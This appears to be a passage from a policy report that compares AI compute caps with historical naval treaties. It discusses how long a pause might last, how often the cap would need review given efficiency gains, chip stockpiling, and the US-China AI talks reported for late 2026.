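Testing during training would catch some problems earlier, and governments could set the triggers well below the level they feared. Neither step would reveal an ability that the tests did not measure. Developers who ran their own tests would also have a reason to test less thoroughly, much as Japan had reason to understate the weight of the Mogamis. Capability tests are therefore more useful for deciding when to tighten a compute cap than for replacing it, because governments can estimate a run's compute before it starts.

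### A cap that buys time

A temporary cap might still be worthwhile if governments used the time to make AI safer. MIRI thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and it would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. Conditions for lifting them could include several years of demonstrated success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

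The time available also depends on who takes part. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for matching the best existing models, not for building superintelligence.

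The Washington treaty provided for a review after eight years. That was soon enough for ship design, which improved only modestly over about fifteen years. If AI developers' methods became three times as efficient each year, the methods would improve by a comparable amount in about two months and become more than 6,500 times as efficient over eight years.

Suppose governments set a cap at a tenth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model. They would have to revise it within about two years if efficiency tripled each year, one year if it rose tenfold, and seven months if it rose sixtyfold. Reviewing the cap every eight years would be safe only if efficiency rose by no more than a third each year, far below the central estimates. The cap would therefore need to be reviewed at least once a year, and officials would need the power to lower it between reviews.

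A review date can encourage countries to prepare for the end of the limits or to strengthen their position before the next negotiation. The American cruiser act of 1929 strengthened the United States' position before the London conference. Governments and companies might similarly stockpile chips before a review of a compute cap.

Governments could reduce this incentive by keeping the cap in force after each review unless they agreed to change it, whereas the naval totals expired on a fixed date. Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also let the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips that factories made each year. A country that left the agreement would have fewer spare chips for a sudden large training run. This limit would address the overhang more directly than a review date, but it would also restrict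 the supply of chips for harmless uses.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Later that month they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set the next exchange for November.

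Before travelling to China that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Its aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

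None of these reported agreements caps training compute. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the two countries' competition in AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

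The incident channel could help build the reporting system that a cap would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. MIRI's plan for introducing its agreement in stages also begins with transparency and confidence-building. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.
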